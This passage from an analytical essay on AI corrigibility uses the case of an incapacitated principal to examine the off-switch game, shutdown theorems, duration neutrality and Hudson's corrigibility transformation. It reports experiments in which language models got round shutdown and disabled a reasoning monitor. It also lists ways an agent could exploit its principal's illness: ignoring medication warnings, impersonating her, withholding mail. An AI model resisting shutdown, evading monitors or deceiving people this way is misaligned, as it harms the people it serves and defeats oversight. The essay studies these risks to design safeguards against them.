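The robot therefore waits for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's answer is useful information.

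The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain what the human wants learns nothing from the human's answer, so it has no reason to wait for a human who might get it wrong. But making the robot as unsure as possible would make it bad at choosing what to do. In the paper's analysis, this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from, and an agent with access to Margaret's mail, bank and broker has a great many.

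### When nobody answers

The published game always has a human who can respond. The extension to an absent human in the next few paragraphs is not part of the paper. Let *p* be the chance that Margaret is incapacitated. If silence means no, waiting achieves something only when she is there to answer, so it is worth 8(1 − *p*). If silence means yes, the agent goes ahead in her absence and gets the 4 it would have got by acting at once. Waiting is then worth

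8(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 8 − 4*p*.

| Chance that she is absent | Act at once | Wait, and silence means no | Wait, and silence means yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If silence means no, the agent does better by acting without permission once *p* passes 50 percent. An agent that cared only about Margaret's interests would therefore stop asking around the point when nobody could catch its mistakes. If silence means yes, the agent never has a reason not to ask. But when Margaret is certain to be absent, the harmful action goes ahead in one case in five, the same rate as if she had no veto.

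A formula in the original paper leads to the same conclusion. Let Δ be the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = *σ*² × *E*[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *E*[*π*′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. An unconscious person's response doesn't depend on the action's value, so *E*[*π*′] is zero and waiting can't be the better choice. Lightning is a similar case in the paper, because a robot has no reason to leave itself open to a random event that switches it off.

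Better values would therefore not remove the agent's preference for acting. The bank has to enforce the rule that silence means no, because the agent will sometimes calculate that breaking the rule would help Margaret.

Waiting looks better if the action can be postponed. Suppose an action keeps a share *v* of its value until Margaret comes home able to judge it. Even if she is certainly absent now, waiting is worth 8*v*, which is more than 4 whenever *v* is above one half. Rebalancing her portfolio would probably keep more than half its value, but renewing her insurance on its last day would not.

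The agent can also ask someone else. If her sister judges each action correctly with probability *a*, asking her is worth

8*a* − 4(1 − *a*) = 12*a* − 4.

Asking the sister is better than acting alone only if her accuracy, *a*, is above two-thirds. If she is as accurate as the relatives in the medical studies, at 68 percent, asking her is worth 4.16, only slightly more than the 4 from acting alone. She would probably be more accurate about the nephew's request, because she may know whether he exists. A question of taste, such as which flat Margaret would like, is closer to those in the medical studies.

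### When the principal answers badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes. They think a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it well. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

The earlier figures for Margaret's approvals can go into the same game. When she is well, she approves 95 percent of the actions she wants and 2 percent of those she doesn't, so waiting for her is worth

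0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.02 × 20 = 7.52.

After the stroke, she approves 90 percent of the actions she would have refused before it. Waiting for her decision is then worth 7.6 − 3.6 = 4, the same as ignoring her.

An agent should not be free to act on that calculation. If it decides that Margaret is impaired, the theory gives it no reason to obey her, even when she tells it to stop. But it could be wrong about her, for example if she speaks slowly but thinks clearly. A sensible rule would have the agent always obey her order to stop, but hold her unusual payments for an independent check. If she stops the agent for a poor reason, the bank's fixed payments still cover the rent.

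### Agents that gain from incapacity

The robot in the off-switch game would rather have the human present. In the example, a rational human raises the value of the decision from 4 to 8, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 4 to get Margaret back or find an equally good replacement. An agent with other aims might do better while she is ill.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains why useful agents might have such aims. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Saying that an agent prefers something means only that it acts as if it does. Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as consistency.

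The first theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does. One condition is that the agent has no objection to tampering as such.

An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this, but the second theorem shows how rare such indifference is. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five to that short run. It can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

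The third theorem concerns patience. If an agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, as any reasonably useful agent would, it will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will give up more to avoid shutdown, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley does not discuss illness, but Margaret is the person who presses the button. If her agent prefers to keep running, her stroke does what tampering would have done, and the agent pays nothing for it. Such an agent could gain in several ways:

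- It could help cause her incapacity by leaving a pharmacy's message about her blood-pressure tablets unopened.
- It could hide it by answering her sister's email in Margaret's name, saying that she is well but busy.
- It could prolong it by not passing on a letter that offers her a place in a rehabilitation clinic.

Hiding is the most likely of these, because the agent can do it without a plan. If its training rewarded it for finishing tasks without interruption, it might treat her sister's email as a routine message. A designer can reduce the danger by denying the agent access to medical mail and messages from close family.

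### How far the theorems apply

Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the most important event, the request to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm. An agent that cares about people's preferences may also object to ignoring the request, even if it saw nothing wrong with staying on before the request. Thorstad compares this to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told.

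Thorstad's objection has some force against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe for humanity. But Margaret is still unprotected, because she can't tell her agent to drop anything. Even if the agent would obey her at once, it may carry on for six weeks if it hears nothing.

Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction to put shutdown above everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. A Google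 DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

These models are no longer current, and the task was harmless. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But the first version of the test, in which nobody asked the models to comply, is closest to Margaret's case. Her agent may learn that its credential expires on Friday while it still has bills to pay, and it has no principal to tell it that letting the credential lapse matters more than finishing the work.

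Researchers also disagree about how an agent will behave in situations that its training didn't include. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offer a proof that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar settings. The proof assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however strange that goal would be in other situations. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either.

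Current models do generalise in this way, but it matters which lesson they have learned. If users in training always came back, an agent might have learned to tell users about its mistakes, or to tell only those who would find out anyway. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour until a user can't find out, for example because they are in hospital. Developers could tell which lesson an agent has learned by training and testing agents with simulated users who fall silent for weeks or return confused.

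### Ignoring how long it runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. The agent can prefer one six-week trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a six-week trajectory and a one-week trajectory, and picks between them at random. It therefore has nothing to gain from delaying its shutdown.

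Thorstad describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026). They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where stepping on a button postponed the end of the game. The researchers gave lower rewards to agents that kept choosing the same length. They measured neutrality as

−Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the game lasts *l* moves. This is highest when every available length is equally likely. They also measured how many coins each agent collected compared with the best possible total for the same length. The agents did almost as well as possible on both measures.

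Thorstad objects that neutrality makes the agents perform worse. In one example, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent steps on the button. An ordinary agent steps on it and collects both coins. A neutral agent does so only half the time, and this would not change if a thousand coins lay beyond the button. Margaret's agent, if neutral, might be as likely to let its authority lapse as to remind her to renew it, even when she is well and wants it to continue.

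Hudson (2025) raises a different objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*. He argues that an agent that ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time will treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, and may spend effort preparing for that outcome.

Neutrality about how long it runs removes a motive for an agent to escape revocation, but not the motive to escape notice or override, which leaves a further gap when the principal is incapacitated. For example, an agent might run for six weeks while Margaret checks on it every evening, or for six weeks while she is unconscious. Because both runs are the same length, a neutral agent is free to prefer the second, in which nobody overrules it.

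### Rewarding an agent for accepting changes

Hudson's own remedy changes the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, such as a new goal or an order to shut down, sent through designated channels. Hudson illustrates the difficulty of getting an agent to accept shutdown with one crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on the way may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to the side disables such requests. An ordinary agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

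The transformation has three steps.

1. The designer lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how well its original goal would turn out if it took that action and refused updates.
3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses. It gets a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting.

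Suppose, with made-up figures, that walking straight to the target and refusing updates is worth 10, that the detour is worth 8, and that accepting updates adds a *δ* of 0.1. The agent earns 10.1 for walking straight and accepting, 10 for walking straight and refusing, and at most 8.1 for the detour, so it walks straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Because it receives the reward before the action takes effect, it gains nothing from what happens to its goal later.

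Hudson also tested a version of the transformation on three language models, using only instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected in their reasoning that they meant to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 percent of the time without the transformed goal and 1 percent of the time with it. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction but does not improve its goal. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) awarded Hudson $14,000 and called the idea "perhaps the most clear advance" among the past year's publications, though not a huge leap.

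Margaret's case shows that the method relies on the principal being able to send updates and thinking clearly when she does. If her login is the only designated channel, no update arrives for six weeks, and the agent pursues its original goal as though she had approved of everything. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update. When the channel works again in the seventh week, the agent accepts whatever Margaret sends, even though she is confused. Her sister therefore needs her own channel, and some of Margaret's changes should wait until a second person approves them.

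Hudson notes in a footnote that the method discourages an agent from giving anything up to prevent updates, but does not strictly discourage preventing them when the agent loses nothing by it. Hudson advises setting up the channels so that the agent always loses something by disrupting them. But an agent can sometimes hide a principal's illness at no loss, just by leaving the hospital's email unanswered so that no update comes. This is another reason for alerts to bypass the agent.

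### Valid orders from the wrong person

An agent may also receive instructions that pass every check but come from someone who shouldn't be in charge. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists compromised human authority, alongside slow and unclear chains of command, as ways an AI system's deference to people can break down. In one of its scenarios, a general orders an AI system that controls a robotic army corps to seize the US Capitol. The general supplies a legal opinion from the Justice Department office whose advice binds the executive branch. The opinion is genuine and arrives through verified channels, but the AI finds its reasoning unsound, and the head of the office is an associate of the general. If the AI obeys, it may be helping a coup, but if it refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above the office's.

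Margaret's case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that in the seventh week the nephew gets her to sign a power of attorney and presents it to the agent. The signature is real, but the agent has good reason to doubt that she understood the document. It can't rule on the document's validity as a court could, but it can hold the payment and refer the document to the bank, which has people who can investigate. This works because a few days' delay does little harm and someone else can decide, and Davidson's AI may have neither advantage.

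The agent should not go further and act against the nephew, for example by locking him out of Margaret's accounts or emailing the family to accuse him of theft. If he turns out to be honest, an accusation will be harder to undo than a delayed payment. An agent that doubts who is in charge should do less, because if it could take on new powers whenever it judged its principal compromised, it would have a reason to reach that judgement.

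### What passivity costs other people

Doing less can also hurt people. Suppose that in the third week the man in the flat below emails Margaret to say that water is coming through his ceiling. A strictly passive agent would read the message and do nothing while his flat floods. He never agreed to rely on her agent, and he can't know that no person has seen his email.

Forwarding his message to the building manager would cost Margaret nothing and commit her to nothing, so she is very unlikely to object. Hiring a plumber is a bigger step, because it spends her money and lets a stranger into an empty flat. The agent should leave that to the manager or her sister unless Margaret authorised it in advance.

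Corrigibility alone gives the agent only a weak reason to help the neighbour. If the agent's sole aim is to remain correctable by Margaret, his ceiling matters only as something she might ask about later. Designers who want an agent to consider other people have to build in that concern separately.

The agent's duties to other people can also conflict with what is good for Margaret. When the insurer asks about the empty flat, an agent that aimed only to keep her covered might say that she was at home. That would deceive the insurer, and might give it grounds to refuse a claim later. Margaret's incapacity doesn't entitle her agent to lie for her, even though she may lose some of her cover if it tells the truth. The agent should reply that it can't currently confirm the answer and that a named contact will be in touch.

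The agent therefore needs a short list of messages it may send in the passive state. It could pass on a warning of danger, say that Margaret is unavailable, ask for more time, and alert her chosen contacts. The vendor could cap the number of messages and limit the recipients to people who already deal with her.

Someone might object that a capable agent could do much more good by acting. In the off-switch game example, acting was worth 4 and doing nothing was worth 0, so a passive agent would give up 40 if ten such decisions came up during the six weeks.

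That figure depends on the agent being right that each action has an 80 percent chance of being good. If the true chance is *x*, acting is worth

10*x* − 20(1 − *x*) = 30*x* − 20,

which is positive only when *x* is above two-thirds. If the true chance is 60 percent, each action loses 2 on average, and ten of them lose 20. A present principal would notice after the first few bad results and change the instructions. While Margaret is unconscious, the agent can repeat the same misjudgement ten times.

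A good record of predicting the principal's real decisions would justify giving an agent more freedom. Margaret's vendor could compare what the agent predicted she would want with what she chose while she was well, separately for each kind of decision. If the agent was right 99 times in 100 about which bills to pay, that would justify giving it some discretion over bills. It would be little evidence that the agent can predict her choices about leases, because she has signed only one since she installed it.
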